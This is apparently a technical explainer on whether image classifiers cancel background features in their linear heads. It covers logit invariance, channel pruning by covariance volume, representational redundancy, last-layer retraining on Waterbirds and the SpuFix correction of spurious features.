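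Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three concepts, two disturbances and eight channels. Each picture had two positions, and its class depended on which two concepts it contained. The method identified all three concepts without error and recovered their encoding directions almost exactly. Its filters also became orthogonal to the disturbances, although nothing in the method explicitly required this. When they dropped the requirement that each filter be orthogonal to the other concepts' patterns, the typical error in measuring a concept rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

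The true directions are unknown in real networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues took photographs that contained a concept and altered the pixels to increase the output of the concept's filter. They then compared the resulting change in the responses with the encoding direction. In a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet, the cosine of the angle between the two was above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 45 degrees) for about 90 percent of the directions. Two random directions among hundreds of channels would be nearly perpendicular, so the agreement is far better than chance, but it is too rough to establish an exact cancellation. An error of this size in the forest's direction could make its contribution to a logit look much larger or smaller than it is.

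Their division of the logit also compares one class's score for a photograph with the same class's score for an artificial input that gives an uncertain prediction, rather than with another class's score. This matters because a single class's score is partly arbitrary.

### Why one class is not enough

Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If u is that list, each logit z_c becomes z_c + u·h, and the softmax function gives

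exp(z_c + u·h) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + u·h) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

because exp(u·h) appears in every term and cancels. The background's contribution to a single logit can therefore be made larger or smaller without changing the classifier's answers.

The table shows three heads for the two-channel example, each with the classes "deer" and "fire engine".

| Head | Weights for "deer" | Weights for "fire engine" | Logit of "deer" | Logit of "fire engine" | Difference |
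|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | s | 0 | s |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | s + d | d | s |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | s/2 | −s/2 | s |

All three heads give the same probabilities for every picture. Head A seems to cancel the background within the logit for "deer". Head B has no negative weights. Its logit for "deer" contains the whole background, but its logit for "fire engine" contains the same amount. The class activation map for "deer" would be blank over the forest with head A and bright there with head B.

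A test for cancellation should therefore use differences between classes. A background with pattern b is harmless if (w_c − w_c′)·b is close to zero for every pair of classes c and c′.

Activation maps of unlikely classes are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) reports that maps for the most probable classes highlight parts of the object, while maps for the least probable ones highlight the background or have low values on the object. The background might be highlighted because it is evidence for the unlikely classes, or only because the object scores lower, since a background score of zero looks bright next to an object score of −10. The difference between two classes' maps would show how much more the background adds to one class's score than to the other's.

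### What weight decay does to the head

Training usually makes one of the equivalent heads more likely than the others. Classifiers commonly learn by reducing the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct class. For one picture, the gradient with respect to the weights of class c is

(p_c − t_c) · h,

where p_c is the probability of the class, and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the targets. Summed over all classes, the gradient is therefore (1 − 1) · h = 0. Each training step raises some classes' weights and lowers others', but it leaves the sum of the weights over classes unchanged in every channel.

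Weight decay, a standard part of training, also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the sum after n steps is

Σ_c w_c(n) = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ · Σ_c w_c(0).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, the sum falls to 37 percent of its starting value after 100,000 steps and to less than 1 percent after 500,000. The learning rate often drops during training, which makes the sum fall more slowly. The individual weights do not all shrink to zero, because the gradient keeps restoring the differences between them. In the table, training with weight decay would lead towards head C, whose squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for heads A and B.

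The argument applies to ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum. It doesn't apply exactly to methods such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. It also fails for losses that treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, because the probabilities then don't have to add up to 1.

Once the summed weights are close to zero, any pattern's average contribution over all classes is also close to zero, whether the pattern comes from the background, a deer, or a list of random numbers. If b is a component that many channels share, such as a response to the whole scene, its coefficient for class c is w_c·b. The average of these coefficients is the dot product of the average weight list and b, which is nearly zero. An average coefficient near zero is therefore no evidence that the head has learned to cancel the background.

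The spread of the coefficients across classes is more informative than their average. Suppose a forest adds 2 to the score for "deer", subtracts 2 from "fire engine" and adds nothing to "tench". Its average contribution is zero, but it changes the gap between the first two classes by 4. If its contributions were 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the gap would change by only 0.2. To cancel the background effectively, a classifier needs background coefficients that are similar across classes and object coefficients that differ.

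### Do negative weights mark the background?

In the two-channel example, head A gives a positive weight to the channel with the object and a negative weight to the channel with only the background. Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that channels with negative weights in real networks do not respond mainly outside the object, so real heads do not work like head A.

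For each picture, they made one activation map from the channels with positive weights for the correct class and another from the channels with negative weights. They then measured how much the active regions in each map overlapped with the box around the object. The overlap was almost identical for the two kinds of map, both on ImageNet and on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

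Similarities between classes may explain this. Bae and colleagues give the example of a channel that responds to the bodies of cats and has a positive weight for "cat". The channel also responds to the similar bodies of dogs, but its weight for "dog" is negative. In a picture of a dog, this lowers the score of the dog's body for "dog". The negative weight helps to distinguish dogs from cats and is unrelated to the background.

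If negative weights often lower the scores of object parts, setting them to zero should improve activation maps. Bae and colleagues tried this with VGG-16, changing the weights only when making the map so that the classifier's predictions stayed the same. The share of objects that the network located correctly rose from 53.7 to 64.3 percent on bird photographs, but only from 59.7 to 60.4 percent on ImageNet. Bae and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on ImageNet because many of its photographs contain several objects, and channels with negative weights often respond to objects other than the labelled one. An unlabelled dog beside a labelled cat is background by the definition used here, so negative weights may lower background scores in such pictures.

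Removing the negative weights did not add noticeable background to the maps. Bae and colleagues explain that channels with positive weights respond mostly to the object, and so strongly that a threshold easily removes the weaker responses around it. The result is evidence against the idea that the maps need negative weights to remove a strong background. But the logit has no such threshold, so many weak background scores can still add up in it.

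These results are compatible with cancellation among channels that each respond to both the object and the background. They contradict the simpler explanation that positive weights mark the object and negative weights mark the background. Shu's account describes a similar cancellation in pixel space, where the positive and negative parts each contain the whole scene and their sum concentrates on the object.

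The size of a weight is also a poor guide to a channel's importance. In one example from Bae and colleagues, a channel for a bird's head had a mean of 2.5 and a weight of 0.04, and a channel for its body had a mean of 9.9 and a weight of 0.01. Both added about 0.1 to the logit. The head channel needed a larger weight because it responded in a smaller area.

### Telling cancellation from suppression

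Swapping backgrounds can distinguish the two mechanisms if the researcher records the channel means as well as the logits. Let Δₖ be the change in the mean of channel k when the same deer moves from a forest to a road, and vₖ the difference between the channel's weights for two classes. The gap between the two logits changes by

N = Σₖ vₖ · Δₖ.

Adding the same contributions without their signs gives the total

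T = Σₖ |vₖ · Δₖ|.

A small N means that the background hardly affects the choice between the two classes, and T helps to show whether this is due to suppression or cancellation. For two channels with vₖ of 1 and −1, changes of 0.1 and 0 would indicate suppression, since N and T are both 0.1. Changes of 5 and 4.9 would indicate cancellation, since N is still 0.1 but T is 9.9.

The head may instead ignore the background. A channel may respond strongly to the forest but have the same weight for both classes, so vₖ is zero. The channel means then change a lot, but there is nothing to cancel.

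| Mechanism | Change in channel means | Total contribution T | Net effect N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder suppresses the background | Small | Small | Small |
| The head ignores the background channels | Large | Small | Small |
| The head cancels the background | Large | Large | Small |

We can judge whether a new background changes the channel means only slightly by comparing that change with the one caused by swapping the object and keeping the background. If the two changes are about the same size, the encoder has not suppressed the background relative to the object. This test also avoids the problem of wide receptive fields, because it does not require deciding which positions belong to the object.

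Some cancellation will happen by chance. If 2,048 contributions have the same size and random signs, the size of their sum averages about 1.8 percent of their total size. A head could therefore have a small ratio of N to T without learning anything about the background. To show that training produced the cancellation, a researcher could shuffle the signs of the contributions many times and check whether the real N is clearly smaller than the shuffled ones. The object's contributions should add up to much more than chance would give.

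The direction of the head's weights provides another clue. When the variation within each class follows the same bell-shaped distribution, the best weights for separating two classes are

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the classes' average channel means and Σ here stands for the covariance matrix within a class. If the background causes a lot of correlated variation within classes, these weights turn away from the difference between the averages to cancel it. Under neural collapse, little of this variation remains on the training pictures, so the head has little left to cancel. Retraining only the head on pictures with new backgrounds can show whether different weights would remove a background that the original ones let through.

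## Does recognition depend on having diverse channels?

Recognition needs diverse channels, but far fewer than most networks have. Researchers can often discard 90 percent of a network's final channels, train a new linear head on the rest and lose little accuracy. When only a few dozen channels remain, it starts to matter which ones were kept. Cancellation would explain this, because a head can remove the background and keep the object only if its channels differ. But a classifier would also need diverse channels for other reasons.

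### Why cancellation needs different channels

Suppose every channel contains some of the same background, plus something of its own. Shu describes channel inversions in this way, as a shared scene B and a residual specific to each channel. If Cᵢ is the amount of shared content in channel i and δᵢ is its residual, a weighted sum of k channels equals

(Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ) · B + Σᵢ wᵢ δᵢ.

To remove B, the weights must satisfy Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ = 0. This is one equation in k unknowns, so it leaves k − 1 independent ways to choose the weights. The head can therefore build the object from at most k − 1 independent combinations of residuals.

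If three channels each contain one unit of background, their weights must add up to zero to cancel it. The table shows the results for two such sets of weights. Every other set that cancels the background is a combination of these two.

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Weights (1, 0, −1) | Weights (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background + antlers | Background + legs | Background | Antlers | Legs |
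| Background + antlers | Background + antlers | Background | Antlers | Antlers |
| Background + antlers | Background + antlers | Background + antlers | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second row, channel 2 is an exact copy of channel 1 and adds nothing, since channels 1 and 3 alone can isolate the antlers. In the third row, any weights that cancel the background also cancel the antlers.

Cancelling the background takes up few of a large network's directions, but with 21 channels, removing 20 independent background components would leave one direction for the object. The argument therefore predicts difficulties when channels are few or nearly identical, but it does not establish how many directions recognition needs. In principle, two are enough for any number of classes if the classes lie around a circle. With 100 evenly spaced classes, however, neighbours would be only 3.6 degrees apart, and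 a little noise would make the network confuse them.

### Choosing channels by volume

Shu uses this reasoning to motivate a method for choosing channels, called covariance-volume selection. It starts from the channel means that the linear head receives and calculates how they vary over a collection of pictures. For two channels with variances v₁ and v₂, covariance c and correlation r, the determinant of the covariance matrix is

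v₁ · v₂ − c² = v₁ · v₂ · (1 − r²).

The determinant is large when both channels vary a lot and zero when one is an exact copy of the other. Geometrically, each channel can be represented as an arrow with one coordinate per picture. Each coordinate is the channel's response to that picture minus its average response, divided by the square root of the number of pictures. Two arrows span a parallelogram, and the determinant is its squared area. For more channels, it is the squared volume of the corresponding box, which is zero if any channel is a weighted sum of the others.

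Finding the set of channels with the largest volume is computationally intractable in general, so the method adds one channel at a time. It begins with the channel that varies most. After that, it always adds the channel with the largest unexplained variance, meaning the variance that a linear prediction from the chosen channels leaves over. If S is the set of chosen channels and Σ the covariance matrix, the unexplained variance of channel i is

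uᵢ = Σᵢᵢ − Σᵢₛ · Σₛₛ⁻¹ · Σₛᵢ.

Adding channel i multiplies the determinant by exactly uᵢ, so each step increases the volume as much as a single addition can.

For example, suppose a researcher wants to keep two of three channels with these variances (on the diagonal) and covariances:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The method first chooses A, which has the largest variance. A leaves 8 − 8²/9 ≈ 0.89 of B's variance unexplained and 4 − 3²/9 = 3 of C's. The method therefore adds C, although B's variance is twice as large, and the determinant is 9 × 3 = 27. Ranking the channels by variance alone would select A and B, whose determinant is only 8. The step-by-step rule does not always find the largest determinant, since B and C would give 8 × 4 − 2² = 28.

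The method uses neither labels nor masks, so it cannot distinguish the object from the background. It may well select a channel that responds only to forest if the amount of forest varies a lot between pictures. The method also does not follow directly from the argument behind it, because the k − 1 directions concern the inversions of a single picture, whereas the volume concerns channel means over many pictures.

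Other researchers developed similar methods to make networks smaller, without any theory of backgrounds. *Spectral Pruning* (2018) also used the covariance between channels to decide which to keep. *Pruning with Compensation* (2021) added channels one at a time and sped up the calculation with the same matrix factorization as Shu's method.

### How many channels can a classifier lose?

Shu tested the method on encoders with fixed weights, training a new linear head on the channels that remained. Shu compared it with choosing the channels with the most energy (the largest squared responses) and with 50 random selections of channels. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

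| Channels removed | Channels kept | Volume | Energy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 88.23 | 88.23 | 88.23 |
| 80% | 205 | 88.01 | 87.91 | 88.02 |
| 90% | 103 | 87.50 | 87.44 | 87.51 |
| 95% | 52 | 86.61 | 86.32 | 86.26 |
| 98% | 21 | 82.20 | 80.17 | 80.72 |

Removing 90 percent of the channels lowered accuracy by less than one point, and choosing channels at random worked as well as the volume method. When 98 percent were removed, the volume method did best and the energy method did worst. A plausible reason is that the strongest channels resemble one another more than randomly chosen ones do.

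Other networks lost more accuracy when channels were removed. The next table shows their accuracy on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 98 percent of the channels removed.

| Network | Channels kept | Accuracy with all channels | Volume | Energy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 21 | 91.75 | 86.93 | 85.49 | 85.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 41 | 89.34 | 81.18 | 80.05 | 54.93 |
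| DenseNet-121 | 21 | 78.99 | 36.17 | 31.34 | 21.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 78.62 | 25.99 | 23.82 | 22.49 |

For ResNet-50, the volume method, which takes similarity between channels into account, beat random selection by 26 points. The energy method, which ranks each channel separately and ignores similarity, beat random selection by 25 points. Nearly all of the volume method's advantage therefore comes from choosing strong channels, and about one point comes from accounting for their similarity.

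The comparison between volume and energy is better evidence that diversity helps. With 98 percent of the channels removed, volume did better than energy in all 16 combinations of network and test, by 1.1 to 6.5 points. But the difference may not be due to diversity alone. A channel that gives the same strong response to every picture has a lot of energy but no variance, and is useless to a classifier. The volume method would reject it even without comparing it to other channels.

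The volume method was not always best when networks kept more channels. When ResNet-18 kept 10 percent of its channels, the volume method scored 77.57 percent on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. Random selection scored 78.64 percent, and the energy method scored 79.72 percent.

Because each head learned new weights, these results show how much useful information the remaining channels contain, but not how the original head used them. Removing channels without retraining instead tests how much the original head depends on them.

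### What happens when pictures are corrupted?

Shu also tested the networks on CIFAR-100-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to the CIFAR-100 pictures. ConvNeXt-Base classified 62.77 percent of these pictures correctly with all its channels, and 61.23 percent with only 10 percent of its channels, chosen by volume. With 98 percent of the channels removed, accuracy was 51.96 percent when the remaining channels were chosen by volume, 50.99 percent when they were chosen at random and 48.98 percent when they were chosen by energy. The comparison is unreliable when fewer channels are removed, because the published averages for energy and random selection are identical to two decimal places at 50, 80, 90 and 95 percent removal, which is probably a copying error.

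As the damage worsened, accuracy fell, and so did three measures of the channel means: the logarithm of the determinant, the total variance, and the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the responses use. The effective rank was about 123 on undamaged pictures, and pruning began to reduce accuracy when fewer than roughly that many channels remained. In the images that Shu reconstructed from the weighted sum of the channels, the object became fainter and the background more prominent. Shu interprets this as a failure of cancellation.

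The measures do not show that a loss of diversity caused the errors. Accuracy and total variance fell much more sharply than the effective rank or the logarithm of the determinant. If all responses shrank by half, the total variance would drop to a quarter but the effective rank would not change, so the pattern looks more like a general weakening of the responses than a loss of independent directions. More severe damage also makes the object harder to recognise, so its contribution to the reconstruction could fade and leave the background more visible even if the head cancelled the background as well as before.

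### Redundancy in other networks

Random selections of channels also work well in many other networks. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied 30 networks by training new linear heads on random parts of the last layer before the classifier. With a random 20 percent of the channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the new head came within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random selections gave almost the same results. They call this diffused redundancy because the useful information is spread across the layer rather than concentrated in a few channels.

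Tasks vary widely in how much of the layer they need. The ResNet-50 could lose 90 percent of the layer's channels on CIFAR-10 and Oxford-IIIT Pet and still keep at least 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy, but it could lose only 50 percent on CIFAR-100 and 20 percent on a collection of 102 kinds of flower. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more channels. Shu's ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy on CIFAR-100, scoring 78.61 percent with a random tenth of its channels and 79.23 percent with all of them. Differences in training may explain this, since Nanda and colleagues found that redundancy depends strongly on the training data and method.

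Their other experiments help explain why random selections of channels work. They compared these selections with principal components, the weighted sums of channels that capture as much of the variance as possible. Above about 20 percent of the layer's size, a random selection did about as well as the same number of leading components, but below that the components did better. A large enough random selection therefore already includes most of the important variation, so choosing channels carefully adds little. This matches Shu's finding that the choice of channels matters mainly when few remain.

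Redundancy also requires a wide layer. When the last layer of a ResNet-50 had only eight channels, the classifier needed more than 90 percent of them. Penalizing correlations between channels during training had almost no effect on redundancy.

Average accuracy can stay high even when a network gets much worse at recognising some classes. Nanda and colleagues found that removing channels hurt a few classes much more than the rest, so a channel that looks redundant on average may still be important for recognising a particular kind of object.

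### Explanations without cancellation

A classifier needs diverse channels even when there is no background to cancel. Suppose the encoder has removed everything except the animal, one channel responds to antlers, and another responds to stripes. A deer produces (1, 0), a zebra (0, 1) and a horse (0, 0), so a linear head can distinguish all three. If the second channel also responds to antlers, the zebra and the horse both produce (0, 0), and no head can distinguish them.

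The number of classes might therefore explain part of the pruning results. If the class averages are equally far apart, as in complete neural collapse, 100 classes require 99 dimensions. On CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-Base lost little accuracy with 103 channels and much more with 21. But the number of classes cannot fully explain the results, because with 52 channels chosen by volume, the network lost 2.9 points on the 37 breeds of Oxford-IIIT Pet and only 1.1 on the 120 breeds of Stanford Dogs.

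Channels may also be redundant because averaging them reduces noise. Averaging n copies of a channel divides the variance of the noise by n if each copy's noise is independent. Exact copies would not have this benefit. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence for this explanation in wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random groups of about 100 and 200 channels, respectively, were enough to reconstruct the full layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors behaved like independent noise. These groups, called clones in the paper, appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no mistakes on the training images.

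Doimo and colleagues did not find clones in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, even when they widened the last layer to 8,192 channels. Half of those channels could not reproduce all the important variation in the rest, so averaging over clones doesn't explain the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in ImageNet networks. A network can still lose many distinct channels and classify well, because identifying the class takes less information than reconstructing every channel.

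In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) found similar redundancy in models that are not convolutional, namely transformers trained to match pictures with captions. After they removed the 164 of 768 directions with the least variance from one model, the correct class was among its top five guesses for 91.1 percent of ImageNet pictures, down from 91.2 percent. Removing 164 random directions lowered this to 89.3 percent. As in Shu's experiments, directions with more variance were more useful, but these researchers explained the result by distinguishing meaningful content from noise, and their explanation did not involve cancelling backgrounds.

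Redundancy also occurs in models that process only text. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Takeshita and colleagues, who randomly removed up to half of the numbers that represent a text and found only minor losses in search and classification performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that keeping a random subset of the numbers worked about as well as keeping the first ones. Because texts have no photographic background, redundancy alone is not evidence that a network cancels the background.

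None of these pruning experiments swapped the backgrounds of the images, so they don't test whether diverse channels help by cancelling the background. A researcher could test this by training one head on a few diverse channels and another on a larger number of similar ones, chosen so that both heads are equally accurate on ordinary photographs. If diversity helps cancel the background, swapping the backgrounds should reduce the second head's accuracy more.

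## What do removing channels and retraining the classifier show?

The background's effect on a classifier's answer depends largely on the linear head. Researchers have reduced this effect without changing the encoder, either by training a new head or by subtracting parts of a logit. Their results show that the encoder often keeps better information about the object than the classifier's answers suggest. They don't show whether the improved heads cancel the background or ignore it.

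### The channels for a cat's tail

Shu also removed channels from a network that classified photographs of Birman cats. The head kept its old weights, unlike in the pruning experiments. Shu first chose one reference photograph and made an inversion of each channel by sending its responses backwards through the network's derivatives to the pixels. An inversion's energy at a pixel is the sum of its squared colour values there. Each channel's score was the share of its inversion's energy on the cat's tail, so a channel with 6 of its 20 units of energy on the tail scored 0.3.

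Shu then applied this ranking to every Birman test picture and removed the channels in three different orders. The table shows the probability of "Birman" with 70 percent of the channels removed.

| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Highest tail scores first | 0.61 |
| Random (50 different orders) | 0.83 |
| Lowest tail scores first | 0.88 |

The ranking from one photograph therefore helped to predict which channels mattered in other photographs of the same breed. The 50 random orders make it unlikely that this was luck. When Shu removed more channels, the probability also fell sharply in the third order. Shu attributes this fall to the loss of diversity.

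The experiment used one class and one reference photograph, so it cannot show how general the result is. Another photograph might produce a different ranking, and the tail was not compared with an ear or a patch of carpet. The high-scoring channels may not be specific to tails. Birmans have dark fur on their faces, ears, legs and tails, so a channel for dark fur would score highly and also respond to the face.

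With a plain linear head, removing channel k changes the logit by −wₖ · xₖ, where wₖ is the channel's weight and xₖ is its mean. We can calculate this change without running the experiment. The experiment shows that channels with high tail scores tend to contribute a lot to the answer.

This result is evidence about regional preference, and every account of background removal predicts it. Removing the channels that respond to the cat would lower the probability of "Birman" even if the encoder had erased the whole background. Shu's test pictures also kept their original backgrounds, so the results do not show whether the background gained influence as channels were removed.

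The probability of the correct class can rise when cancellation fails. In the two-channel example with the deer, removing the negative channel raises the "deer" logit from 3 to 12 when there are many branches. The removal looks helpful, but the logit now depends heavily on the branches.

### A new head for the same encoder

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the encoder and replaced the head. Their main test was Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting birds from CUB-200-2011 onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds.

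In the training pictures, about 95 percent of the birds of each kind appear on a matching background. Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation and test sets.

A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95 percent of the training pictures and wrong for every mismatched one. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background, and focus on the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

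Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1 percent when they weighted the four groups as in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9 percent. They then replaced the head with one trained on about 500 validation pictures, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9 percent, and average accuracy fell to 94.2 percent.

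The improvement is much too large to be sampling error. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) lists 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land in the two mismatched test groups. Even in the smaller group, an accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

A new head can't recover what the encoder has discarded, so the encoder must have kept the information that distinguishes the birds, and the old head used it poorly. Both heads received the same channels, so suppression in the encoder can't explain the difference between them. The new head must ignore or cancel more of the background.

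Part of the gain probably comes from the new head ignoring some channels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained it with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and worst-group accuracy was lower without the penalty, at 87.7 percent. But the penalty also keeps a head with 2,048 channels from memorizing 500 pictures, so this comparison doesn't settle whether ignoring channels contributed to the gain.

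### The same birds on grey

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of four ResNet-50s that differ only in which Waterbirds pictures they were trained on.

| Training pictures | Birds on land or water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent mismatched | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 5 percent mismatched | 73.8 | 93.7 |
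| None mismatched | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network had no mismatched pictures in its Waterbirds training. It classified such pictures very badly, but it recognised the birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

The result in the last row is more surprising because that network could not have learned from Waterbirds that water predicts waterbirds. Its training pictures contained no water, yet real backgrounds still lowered its accuracy by 20 points, compared with about 3 points for the network trained on equal numbers of matching and mismatched pictures. A network seems to need varied backgrounds in training to learn to ignore them. This fits cancellation, since a head can learn to cancel only the variation in its training data. But the encoder also changed during training and may have learned to suppress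 the backgrounds.

When Kirichenko and colleagues made the scene the label and the bird the misleading clue, the network relied too much on the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4 percent on whole pictures and 93.1 percent on scenes without birds. This shows that the networks were not biased towards backgrounds in particular.

They also compared the logits for whole pictures with those for the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the last two was close to the logit for the whole picture. For example, if the bird alone gives −2 and the background alone gives 3, the whole picture gives about 1, so the background reverses the answer. The background logits varied and correlated with the logits for the whole pictures. They would have been nearly constant if the original head had cancelled the backgrounds.

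A later test on Waterbirds confirms that the background can help and hurt the same classifier. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a classifier based on image segments on 1,000 pictures with and without their backgrounds. Removing the background raised accuracy in the two hardest groups, from 70.5 to 78.1 percent and from 77.0 to 84.1 percent, but lowered it in the two easiest groups from about 98 to 89 percent. The outlines used to remove the background came from the classifier's own processing, so some background may have remained.

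### Where the object information comes from

The success on Waterbirds depends on earlier training. The next table shows Kirichenko and colleagues' worst-group accuracies for encoders with different training.

| Encoder's training | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet only | None | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9 | 53.9 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the new head recovered almost no useful information from the encoder trained only on Waterbirds. Most of the useful information was in the ImageNet encoder before it was trained on Waterbirds. The results therefore do not show that a network can learn to recognise birds from a few thousand pictures in which the background nearly always predicts the label.

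Earlier training on ImageNet matters less on some other tasks. CelebA is a collection of portraits in which the label is hair colour and gender is the misleading clue. A new head raised worst-group accuracy on it from 39.8 to 85.0 percent in a network that had not been trained on ImageNet.

A new head can also succeed with features the encoder learned for another purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second small picture, such as a coat or a dress, and labeled each image by the lower picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. A new head on the same encoder still identified the lower picture accurately in two of the three versions of the task.

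They then trained an encoder on the upper digits alone and gave it a new head for the lower pictures. Although the encoder had learned only to distinguish 0 from 1, the new head correctly classified 92.1 percent of the coats and dresses. Success with a new head therefore does not prove that the encoder learned about the object during training. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training pictures, the original encoders did better than this control, so they had learned something about the lower pictures.

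When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds pictures, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 percent, so the network cannot have learned the missing knowledge of birds from the few hundred pictures used for retraining.

Retraining the head also helps an ordinary ImageNet encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head on one to sort ordinary photographs into Xiao and colleagues' nine categories. The model correctly classified 92 percent of objects on black backgrounds but only 86 percent on random backgrounds. Adding pictures with random backgrounds to the head's training data improved accuracy on such pictures and slightly reduced it on the original photographs.

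However, a new head can use only the features the encoder provides. In a test of whether a ResNet-50 classifies by shape or texture, retraining only the head on pictures with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4 percent.

Later studies mostly support the idea that ordinary encoders keep useful object features. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to resist misleading clues. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues in which retraining the last layer performed best on average on tasks where the misleading clue was unknown.

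Changing the encoder instead can make a model worse at other tasks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) modified CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, to make their encoders ignore backgrounds. The models became better at classifying birds, but their ability to recognise scenes and other objects collapsed. The result resembles the earlier example of an encoder that erased spider webs, although these models are not convolutional classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

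### Subtracting bird feeders from hummingbirds

A researcher can also leave the head unchanged and subtract the harmful part of a logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for features that can make a classifier name an object that isn't in the picture. For example, a classifier could label a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird", one of graffiti "freight car", and one of eucalyptus "koala".

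For each class, they began with the list of contributions wₖ · xₖ that the channels make to the logit. They subtracted the average list for the class's training pictures and looked for the directions in which the lists varied most, a method called principal component analysis. If v is one of these directions, with length 1, and c is the picture's difference from the average list, the component adds

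α = (sum of the entries of v) · (v·c)

to the logit. The logit is the sum of all the components' α values and a constant for the class.

Suppose there are two channels and the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). In one photograph, the first channel contributes 5 more than average and the second contributes the average amount, so c is (5, 0). Projecting c onto the two directions gives 4 and 3, and the entries of the directions sum to 1.4 and −0.2. The first component therefore adds 1.4 × 4 = 5.6 and the second adds −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, for a total of 5, which matches the sum of the channel contributions in c. A component can thus combine many channels, each of which can also belong to other components.

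To find out what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a grey picture and changed its pixels to increase α. With an ordinary network this tends to produce noise, so they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes. For each class, they considered the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently.

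A person then looked at these pictures and at the training photographs with the highest α values. They labeled a component harmful if both sets of images consistently showed something other than the object and heat maps also highlighted areas outside it. This review took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the choices, 322 harmful components remained across 233 classes.

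Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, subtracts a harmful component from the logit only when α is positive. If the first component in the example represents bird feeders, SpuFix subtracts 5.6. It needs no retraining. They transferred it to another network by searching that network's contributions for the direction that varied most closely with the original component.

They tested the correction on real photographs that didn't show the class's object, using 75 for each of 100 harmful features. Their score is the probability that a classifier assigns the class more strongly to a random picture of the object than to one of these photographs. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

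| Network | Score before | Score after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-L, trained first on a larger ImageNet | 0.893 | 0.898 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained first on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

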